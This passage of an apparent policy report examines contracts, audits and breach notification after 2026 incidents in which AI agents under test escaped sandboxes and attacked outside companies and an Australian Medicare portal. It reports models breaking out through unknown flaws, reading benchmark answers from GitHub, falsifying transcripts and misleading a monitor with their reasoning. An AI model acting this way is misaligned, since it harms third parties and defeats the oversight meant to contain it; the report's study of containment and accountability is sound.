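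Investigators need records from both companies, since the developer holds the model's text and the evaluator holds the network logs. The January incident in Irregular's environment came to light about seven months later. If a contract had let the evaluator delete its logs after 90 days, they would have been gone by then. Irregular wants companies to agree on a framework for sharing transcripts before an incident occurs.

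In an indemnity, one party promises to cover certain losses of another. Tying the payment to a control, such as a closed network, is simpler than dividing losses by cause. If the evaluator promised a closed network and the network was open, it pays an agreed share whatever the model did. Under a division by cause, the evaluator would pay for faults in the sandbox and the developer for misbehaviour by the model. But most of the harm in the Irregular incidents required both, and lawyers could argue for years over which was the real cause. Claims by outsiders follow other rules, because a contract binds only the companies that signed it.

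### What is public about real terms

Nobody outside the companies knows which of these terms Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had agreed with Irregular. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* says how the parties allocated responsibility "remains unknown", and the companies' own posts don't mention indemnity or insurance. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that none of the four companies would say whether any victim was considering legal action. Irregular also declined to say whether the same fault had affected other customers.

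More is public about METR's agreements with Anthropic, because METR states some of the terms at the top of its reviews. For the review published on 20 October 2026, Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. They expected the terms to differ in future.

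The terms had changed by the time METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers, had included a similar statement about redactions.

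These terms protect the developer's secrets and the evaluator's freedom to speak, but they don't cover who is responsible for securing a sandbox. The best-documented contracts in the field are therefore of little help with containment.

### Anthropic's rules for its partners

Anthropic has published a detailed list of what it now expects from outside testers. It paused external cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents, and by 31 August it had resumed them under the new rules. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had been building up its monitoring for months, but that work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

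| Requirement | Failure it addresses | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, and keys kept outside the sandbox | The open connection in Irregular's environment | A path that opens during the run |
| A check of this configuration before every evaluation | Nobody is known to have tested the claim "no internet access" | A change between runs of the same evaluation |
| An attempt by the model to escape, under close supervision | OpenAI's models breaking out through unknown flaws | Flaws that the model doesn't find, or doesn't report |
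| Confirmation that the task is solvable | Models looking elsewhere after losing their target | A target that disappears halfway through |
| Scope in every prompt, phrased as instructions | A false claim about the internet, and AISI's unwritten limits on using it | A model that ignores the instruction |
| Live monitoring by a system that knows the scope | Intrusions that went unnoticed for days or months | A monitor that believes the model's excuses |

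Anthropic writes that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", but doesn't say which party should do this. The developer and the evaluator could each read it as the other's job. The agreements that partners sign may be more specific, but they aren't public.

Checking beforehand that a task is solvable doesn't guarantee that it will stay solvable. Two of Anthropic's models lost their targets partway through a run, and both tasks would probably have passed an earlier check. The evaluator would also have to monitor the target during the run and end the exercise if it disappeared.

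Asking a model to break out of its sandbox is itself risky. Anthropic wants partners to keep the attempt offline, tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds, and ideally use a second sandbox. The American guidance similarly advises organisations to use AI for such attacks only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems.

Clear instructions and better models should both help, but neither can replace a closed network. Anthropic later tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

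The monitoring rule may need revision. It tells evaluators to monitor the model's thinking, but Anthropic later found that Mythos 5's thinking had misled one of the company's older monitors. An evaluator could run two monitors and show the thinking to only one of them.

### When a test needs the internet

Anthropic allows exceptions to the offline rule, and says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This is a sensible test, and AISI's July set-up would have failed it because nobody had built a monitor for that range. The rule doesn't specify who decides if the two organisations disagree.

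They may well disagree. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that measuring a model's abilities requires getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". Lahav and others suggest giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular has a stake in the answer, but a test that understates what a criminal could do also puts outsiders at risk.

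A contract that gives an agent limited web access has to list the permitted sites and what the agent may do on each. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in a sandbox that blocked most of the web. According to ComplexDiscovery, the sandbox's list of permitted sites, meant for maintaining software packages, included GitHub. The model downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers. A contract clause permitting "package downloads" would have allowed that connection.

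### OpenAI's playbook and Irregular's white paper

OpenAI published its own advice on outside testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, on 29 May 2026, about two months before the incidents came to light. The playbook is almost entirely about whether a test result is valid. It advises evaluators to state the claim they are testing, describe the harness and check for problems that distort scores. In one of its examples, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after METR disqualified successes in which the model had cheated.

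The playbook barely covers containment. It calls for details of the model, tools, harness and safeguards, but not of the network boundary or who checked it. It does warn about "broken problems", including tasks nobody can solve, because they make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic's rules treat the same defect as a safety risk. An evaluator that followed the playbook in June would have had a reason to look for unsolvable tasks, but only to keep the score accurate.

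Some of the playbook's advice may make containment harder. It recommends that evaluators measuring a model's abilities draw out its strongest credible performance, often by allowing it more tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Longer runs also give a model more time to leave its scope, and the Irregular incidents usually happened late in a run. A contract could therefore require stronger monitoring whenever the token limit is raised.

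On 4 August, OpenAI promised a review of third-party testing that would cover almost every operational term in the first table, as well as how to handle credentials and identify higher-risk tests. It did not list indemnity or insurance among the topics. OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers, but it did not promise to publish the results of the review.

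Irregular is writing a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely, including when to allow internet access, and OpenAI intends to take part. As of early December 2026, Irregular does not appear to have published it. Irregular knows better than most evaluators how these tests can fail. But if evaluators and developers write the standard together, the outsiders who would bear the harm will not be represented.

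### Two or three days to deliver

Irregular's usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours makes all these promises harder to keep. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run leaves 14 hours of a 48-hour job for setting up the test, checking it and reviewing the results.

An evaluator can build a network and test its connections before the job begins, but it can't start the escape attempt until it has the model it will test. Anthropic recommends carrying out that attempt "at length", because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If the attempt took 12 hours, the evaluator in this example would have two hours for everything else.

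The contract can relieve the time pressure by starting the evaluation period only after the containment checks have passed, and by pausing it whenever either party halts a run. Otherwise an engineer who sees something odd has to choose between investigating and delivering on time. The developer would have to accept that a failed check could delay a release. It could reduce that risk by giving the evaluator an early version of the model for the escape attempt, though the final version might behave differently.

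### Who should own the boundary by default

Even a careful contract will leave something out, so it helps to know who should be answerable when the contract names nobody.

Some people would hold the developer responsible no matter who runs the test. Anthropic came close to this position when it promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, lean the same way by assigning every technical measure to the developer. The law firm Jones Walker points out that a configuration error and an escape are different failures of governance, but that the harm looks identical to the companies affected. This also fits the view, since those companies have little reason to care which organisation was at fault.

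Government guidance tends more towards holding whoever operates the environment responsible. The American practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and they refer to controls that "the operator" imposes, though their list of definitions doesn't define that term. The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, is mainly for senior leaders who authorise and manage such tests. AISI acted on the same principle when it rebuilt its own environment and rethought the design of its tests.

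A third option is to assign responsibility for each control separately. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to "secure the systems they control". This list, too, omits evaluators, although an evaluator that calls a model through an API might count as a user.

**Power.** The developer can stop most tests by refusing to provide the model. But it usually can't close a port on the evaluator's network, so if it owned the boundary, it would be responsible for a control it can't operate. It has no power over tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The operator can change the network whether the model is open or not. Dividing the duties gives each one to the party with the access to carry it out, but leaves no one responsible for combinations of gaps, such as AISI's missing filters and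 open network.

**Knowledge.** The developer knows the model best. Anthropic blamed the incidents on biased reasoning and recklessness, and it had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. An unreleased model may not have a system card yet, so the evaluator needs the developer to share what it has seen in training. The evaluator knows the machines, the credentials and the intended targets. Closing a network mostly requires the evaluator's knowledge, but deciding how many barriers to build also requires some of the developer's.

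Suppose an evaluator needs one hour to check a sandbox it built, and a developer needs ten because it has to learn the layout first. If the evaluator uses the same sandbox for three developers, separate checks by the developers take 30 hours in total, so having the evaluator check it once saves 29 hours. The developers can still ask for the recorded result, which takes minutes to read.

**Ability to pay.** The developer is usually the better choice here. Suppose an evaluator has £2 million in assets, and a test has a 1% chance of causing £20 million of damage. Preventing that damage is worth up to £200,000 to all parties combined. But the evaluator can lose no more than its £2 million, so on financial grounds alone it would spend at most £20,000 on prevention. Even an unlimited indemnity from this evaluator would cover at most £2 million.

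Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, so it could probably pay for an ordinary breach. Many non-profit and academic evaluators could not, and unlimited liability might drive them out of the field. Insurance would help pay the victims, but it could also make the evaluator less careful. An insurer can prevent this by refusing to pay unless the evaluator has recorded a connection test before the run.

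On balance, the operator of the environment should own containment by default, because it can close the network, knows what is on it and can check it most easily. By this rule, OpenAI is responsible for containment in its internal test, AISI in its cyber range and Irregular in its simulated companies. The developer should still keep the key inactive until it has seen proof of containment, and should cover losses beyond the evaluator's means, since it profits most from the model. Dividing duties works well for separate controls such as keys and classifiers, provided the operator remains answerable for the combination.

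### The evaluator's independence

Making the developer the owner would also give it more control over the people who judge its model. A developer with the right to halt dangerous runs could also use it to halt embarrassing ones. Detailed inspections of the test environment could reveal the tasks to the developer. The playbook recommends private or newly written tasks because a model may do better on ones it has seen in training. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

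Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets some conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. It also announces that a METR team will get access much like an employee's. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight. Closer access lets an evaluator find more, but the developer can withdraw it.

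Part of this problem is solved if the evaluator owns containment and the developer has only narrow safety powers. For example, the developer could demand proof that the network is closed without seeing the tasks. The November terms between METR and Anthropic suggest a way to handle the developer's right to stop runs. The developer would keep it, and the evaluator could publish how often the developer used it and whether the lost runs affected the findings.

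Contract clauses can't protect an evaluator if a developer withholds its next model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep new models from AISI, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one twice within a month. Testing in the US also depends on companies' consent. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the government's first such agreements with the two companies in 2024, and an executive order of June 2026 kept early access to models voluntary. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access may accept a short deadline or a vague isolation clause because it fears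 losing access if it objects.

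## Audit: proving that the boundary is closed

An evaluator can promise in a contract to keep its network closed, but the developer still needs evidence that it is closed on the day of the test. The weakest evidence is a statement that a control exists, such as a written policy that sandboxes have no internet access. An auditor can provide stronger evidence by establishing that the control worked over several months. In a connection test, someone tries to reach the internet from the sandbox just before a run, which shows what that network allows at that moment.

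In the Irregular incidents, the models' prompts contained only the weakest kind, a statement that there was no internet access.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 is a common type of security audit for companies that handle other organisations' data. An accounting firm examines the company's controls under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. In a Type 1 audit, the firm judges whether the controls were well designed as of a single date. A Type 2 audit also covers what Cyrus, a maker of software-development tools, calls "the operational effectiveness of our controls over time".

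METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform METR uses to run its evaluations. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, and signed its opinion that December. The opinion depends on the controls having operated effectively, which a Type 1 auditor doesn't test, so it is closer to a statement that the controls exist than to proof that they worked.

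The company under audit decides which systems the auditor examines. METR included its evaluation machines, data stores and web viewer, but left out "developer sandboxes and non-production accounts". These sandboxes are probably where METR's engineers try out code, not the ones that hold models under test. But if an engineer at any evaluator tried out a new hacking exercise in a developer sandbox, a model could reach the internet from a system the auditor never examined.

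The company also writes the commitments that the auditor judges it against. METR's commitments are mainly about keeping intruders out and protecting data. Its description of data communications covers how traffic enters the platform, but not which outside systems the sandboxes can reach. That is reasonable in an audit meant to reassure partners about their secrets, but containment is meant to protect outsiders from what happens inside. Irregular similarly observes that few security tools protect third parties from an AI system that attacks from within. An evaluator could add a commitment that its sandboxes can reach only the model's API, and the auditor would then have to examine that commitment.

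### Suppliers and customers outside the audit

METR rents its machines from AWS. Insight Assurance left AWS's services out of the examination, which auditors call carving out a supplier, and assumed that AWS would meet its responsibilities. METR checks this by reading AWS's SOC 2 report once a year and monitoring AWS's services in its daily work. A developer that relies on METR's report therefore also relies on AWS's auditor, whose work it may never have seen.

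This arrangement is sensible if everyone agrees on what the supplier does. METR lists guarding the data centres and destroying old equipment as the two controls it needs from AWS. But elsewhere in the same document, it makes AWS responsible for designing and configuring METR's system architecture. Under AWS's published division of duties, customers configure their own virtual machines and firewalls. METR evidently does at least some of this, since it manages infrastructure changes through its own code. The sentence about system architecture may be standard wording that nobody adapted, but a reader who took it literally would think that a company the auditor had not examined was responsible for the network settings.

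SOC 2 reports can also list controls that the auditor assumes the customer operates. METR states that it needs no such controls, but another evaluator might state that the developer must confirm each test's network settings. A developer that read only the auditor's favourable opinion would not know about this duty, yet the evaluator could truthfully say it had disclosed it.

Many readers see only a summary of an audit's findings. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, writes in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* that its auditor identified "no exceptions". It offers a public summary and provides the full report on request. The result is good news about the controls the auditor tested, but a partner needs the full report to find out whether those included the one it cares about.

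### How a clean report can coexist with an open path

Suppose an evaluator has a Type 2 report for January to June with no exceptions. One of the evaluator's controls requires a second engineer to approve the network settings of every new test environment. The evaluator built 400 environments in that period, and one of them had an open network because nobody gave the approval. If the auditor checked a random 25 of the 400, it had about a 6% chance of picking the open one.

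The auditor could also pick an open environment and find nothing wrong. If a second engineer had approved the settings without noticing the open path, the control would have worked as written, because the rule required only an approval, not a connection test. The audit would also have missed the environment if the evaluator had built it in July, after the audit period, or in an account outside the audited system.

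The audit still has some value. An evaluator that reviews changes, removes old accounts and keeps logs will probably make fewer mistakes, and its logs will help investigators after an accident. But the developer needs to know whether the boundary of one particular environment is closed now, and a report on the evaluator's general practices can't show that.

### Searching transcripts for intrusions

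A developer could instead read transcripts of past runs to see whether any model had reached the internet. Anthropic found six runs with intrusions among the 141,006 it first searched. If its staff had read a random sample of 10,000 of those transcripts, each of the six would have had a 7.1% chance of being included. The chance of missing all six would have been about (1 − 0.071)^6, or 64%, leaving about a 36% chance of including at least one.

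| Transcripts read at random | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including the Mythos 5 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,410 (1%) | 6% | 1% |
| 10,000 (7%) | 36% | 7% |
| 55,400 (39%) | 95% | 39% |

Four of the six runs attacked the same company, so if Anthropic had found any of the six in a sample of 10,000 runs, it would most likely have found one that attacked that company. The chance that the sample would include at least one run from each of the three incidents was about 0.1%.

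These figures also assume that readers recognise every intrusion in the transcripts they read. If they noticed only half, the chance of finding one in a sample of 10,000 would fall from 36% to about 20%. At ten minutes per transcript, reading the sample would take one person more than 200 eight-hour days, and many of these transcripts are far too long to read in ten minutes.

A sample also can't reveal incidents missing from the list it is drawn from. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the January incident, so no sample of the 141,006, however large, could have included it.

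Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, a job of 3,000 simulations has at most a 26% chance of at least one intrusion. An evaluator could therefore read every transcript and correctly find no intrusion, even though the network was open throughout.

Automated monitoring makes it possible to read everything, but because intrusions are rare, most alerts can be false. Suppose a monitor catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1% of the other runs. If 1 run in 10,000 contains an intrusion, a million runs produce 100 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly 99% of the alerts are false. The 1% rate is optimistic for a hacking test, because Irregular finds that existing tools flag most of the attacks that the exercise permits. Anthropic had the same problem in its wider search, where the first pass flagged about 1.3 million transcripts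 for each of the seven runs with an intrusion.

Any contact with the internet is easier to look for than an intrusion, because it is likely to be more common. If, say, 1% of runs had made some harmless contact, a random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### Testing the path before a run

A connection test is better still, because it can find an open path before a model uses it. If the sandbox has a direct route to the internet, trying to open one outside website will usually reveal it within seconds. The engineer should first run the same test on a machine known to be online. Otherwise, a failed attempt might only mean that the website was down or the test was broken.

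The result applies only to the environment the engineer tested. Irregular often varies the parameters between simulations, so one test in the morning might not cover a job that runs thousands of simulations. The evaluator could build the test into the start of every simulation and have the harness stop if the connection succeeds. The evaluator could also repeat the test every hour, which would limit how long a path that opened during a 34-hour run could go unnoticed.

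The accidents of 2026 show how much depends on where the engineer runs the test.

| Accident | Test from the model's own machine | Test from every machine, with every credential in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Would find the direct connection | Would find it |
| Research model and early Opus 4.6 | Could miss the route, which went through the target machines | Would probably find it |
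| Mythos 5 | Could miss the route, which depended on credentials the model found | Would find it if the tester knew about those credentials |
| OpenAI's models | Would miss the route, because the sandbox had no direct connection | Would miss it, because it depended on unknown software flaws |
| AISI's agents | Would report an open network, as AISI intended | Would report the same |

We can therefore say with some confidence that the simple test would have caught one of Anthropic's four incidents. The thorough test would probably have caught all four, which is a strong argument for using it. An evaluator can largely automate the thorough test because it built the machines.

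Neither version helps much with OpenAI's or AISI's accident. Finding unknown flaws requires something closer to the supervised escape attempt that Anthropic now asks of its partners. Even that proves only that one model failed to get out in the time it had. In AISI's case the path was open on purpose, so the useful evidence would have been that the monitoring system had already caught a staged violation.

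### Investigating at OpenAI

After an accident, outside investigators can sometimes establish what an audit or a test missed. The best-documented example is METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of that work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

The three investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their early drafts, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but used free API credits worth roughly $400,000.

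OpenAI set the period under investigation, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's own account. The investigators could therefore explain how agents had cooperated on the message board, but not who should have noticed that the sandbox had a way out.

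OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements. Their review is useful, but the report gives OpenAI's description of CrowdStrike's work.

The investigators had to rely on OpenAI for their data, so they tested whether it was complete. They picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts they had received for the action that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The board's contents also came from OpenAI, so the test couldn't rule out all missing data, but it would probably have exposed a large gap like the one in Anthropic's first search.

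Two other limits were harder to overcome. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't query because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agents under review, and in one case didn't make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious.

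The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. All the cases they found were small experiments, but a transcript is still not a perfect record of what a model did. An investigator also needs a record that the model can't edit, such as traffic logs that the host keeps outside the sandbox.

A day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of what such an investigation requires. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, obtain complete transcripts or working environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI it got interviews and most of the transcripts. Its agreement with Anthropic over the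 Irregular incidents looks closer to the list, since it runs for an initial eight weeks and allows employees to share confidential information.

### Who decides what investigators may publish

The terms of METR's work varied considerably within a few months.

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's accident (August) | Six days on site, with transcripts and interviews | Can redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
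| Anthropic's August risk report (reviewed in October) | The risk report only | Can veto publication or redact any part |
| Standing access at Anthropic (announced in October) | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto; can redact only narrow categories set in advance |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research speed (November) | Extensive, including non-public evidence | Can redact any non-public information, but METR can disclose that it did |

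The October announcement looks like a clear improvement. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the arrangement covers six METR researchers. Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customers' data, legally privileged material and details of its model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

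Yet three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had a broader condition that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment may have begun under older terms, or the "narrow" categories may be wider in practice than they sound. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust.

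Evidence about containment should be easier to publish than details of how a company trains its models, which could be very valuable to competitors. The result of a connection test is of almost no use to them. A developer might have good reason to redact the name of the person who approved an open network, but would find it much harder to justify redacting the fact that nobody had checked the network.

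### Is access from the subject independence?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and quotes its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

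Wijk and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this objection. They write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and were open about the problem, but a bank supervisor wouldn't face it, because its access doesn't depend on an invitation.

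METR is arguably more financially independent than an ordinary auditor, who is paid by the company under audit. The free credits are a smaller concern, since METR spent them on the investigation. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial half of that standard fairly well, but an investigator that needs a company's laptops, transcripts and permission depends on it operationally almost by definition.

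The objection is therefore right that an investigator with revocable access lacks the authority to insist on a question the company has ruled out. For containment, that would include asking who approved the network and who was supposed to test it. The findings can still be useful, though. The investigator can report damaging facts, and readers can judge the result better when they know the scope, the redactions and who chose the data.

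Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra warns that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute. "This sandbox can't reach the internet" is a simpler claim, which an outsider can refute with one successful connection. Auditors could start by testing the network while researchers work out how to assess the model.

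### Who audits the evaluators

Evaluators hold developers' keys and secrets, so their security matters too. METR (2026) disclosed that outsiders had attacked its systems in two incidents earlier that year.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal machine rented from AWS. A flaw in the researcher's app silently switched off its login check and left the machine open to the public internet for several days. An intruder obtained an API key from the machine and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. The key worked only for public models.

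METR had its clean SOC 2 report at the time, and the report may well have been accurate. METR had explained in February that its central login system accepted only a strong form of authentication. But the key was on a personal machine, outside the platform the auditor had examined. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on other people's infrastructure.

METR was slow to notice the theft because its normal work also uses huge numbers of tokens and produces odd errors. Irregular had a similar problem finding forbidden attacks among permitted ones. Free credits made METR's problem worse because no bill arrived and nobody could set a spending limit on that type of key. The developer was serving the requests and could presumably see the usage too, but METR's account doesn't mention a warning from it.

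In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. Around the same time, it accidentally exposed a way to query unpublished evaluation data. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but it contained some sensitive model output. METR took the service down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher found and reported it. METR believes that the attackers never used the flaw and that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

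Insight Assurance examined the design of METR's platform, and the security consultancy Calif confirmed METR's findings about the stolen key and later tried to break into its systems. Neither appears to have examined whether models in METR's tests could reach and harm third parties. METR says its own initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promises a fuller update. Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, but its account of the incidents doesn't mention an outside auditor.

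California's legislature has been working on SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, which would provide outside checks. *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers the bill. Such a framework could have a public body oversee the verifiers. It would help with containment only if it covered the verifiers' own test networks as well as their judgements about models, for example by requiring a connection test in front of an outside witness.

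## Notification and liability to outsiders

When a model attacks a shop's website by mistake, the shop has no contract with the developer, the evaluator or the host. It can't demand a connection test, read the transcripts or claim under an indemnity that those companies agreed among themselves. It depends on somebody telling it about the attack and on the law making somebody pay. The warning has to come first, because the shop can't change its passwords or sue anyone over a break-in it doesn't know about.

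### How long the warnings took

The delay consists of the time the people running the test take to discover what the model did and the time they then take to tell others.

| Incident | Who needed to know | From breach to discovery | From discovery to first notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal test | Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day, though Hugging Face had already found the intrusion |
| Opus 4.7 in Irregular's environment | Breached company | About three months | 3 days |
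| Mythos 5 in Irregular's environment | Breached company | 6 days | 3 days |
| AISI's cyber range | OpenAI, as a developer | 3 days | 6 days |
| Medicare statistics portal | Australian government | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

Promises to notify outsiders quickly usually cover only the time after a breach is discovered. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that his company would have reported a breach like the Medicare one "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's record in July supports him, since it tried to contact the victims three days after identifying them. But by then the company that Opus 4.7 attacked had gone about three months without a warning, although the evidence had been in Anthropic's transcripts throughout.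 A deadline that starts at discovery gives developers no reason to search for breaches and may even discourage them from searching.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it sets many such questions to train models to find and analyse published information. The task was not a hacking test, and OpenAI does not mention an outside evaluator.

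Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the national health insurance system. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal files, created a small test file and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

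OpenAI's models also visited other Australian sites that month. Agents used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system, and a model obtained settings, logs and other internal information from a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales. The material taken from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public.

Some security researchers doubted that the Medicare incident was a hack at all. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived code from the site and found that it directed visitors to a guest entrance that needed no login. The files the agent wrote might have been chart images that the site created for every visitor. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs at the time. Three days after the article appeared, OpenAI published a fuller account, saying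 that the model ran commands and found a way to gain non-public access. Both accounts could be true if the guest entrance was open to everyone but accepted instructions that its designers never meant to allow. Legally, using an entrance that a site offers to everyone may not be unauthorised access.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while searching old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI sent the five-paragraph message to an address for security tips from the public.

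The government then added delays of its own. Staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't begin work on the email until the afternoon of Friday 11 September. They started validating the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator found out nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

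OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October hearing that the company had waited because "we wanted to understand more of the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. After waiting at least four weeks, OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The delay therefore did not prevent an important error, and an earlier warning that stated what OpenAI did not yet know would have been more useful.

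OpenAI could also have disclosed the breach through a better channel than a public inbox. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and says Altman didn't mention the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government, because officials had designed and tested their procedures for malicious attacks and didn't consider the wider implications early enough.

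In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. It says it now notifies affected parties immediately, and it is reviewing tests back to November 2025. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Many of the other organisations may also have been unaware, in which case they knew only what OpenAI chose to tell them.

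### What American laws require developers to report

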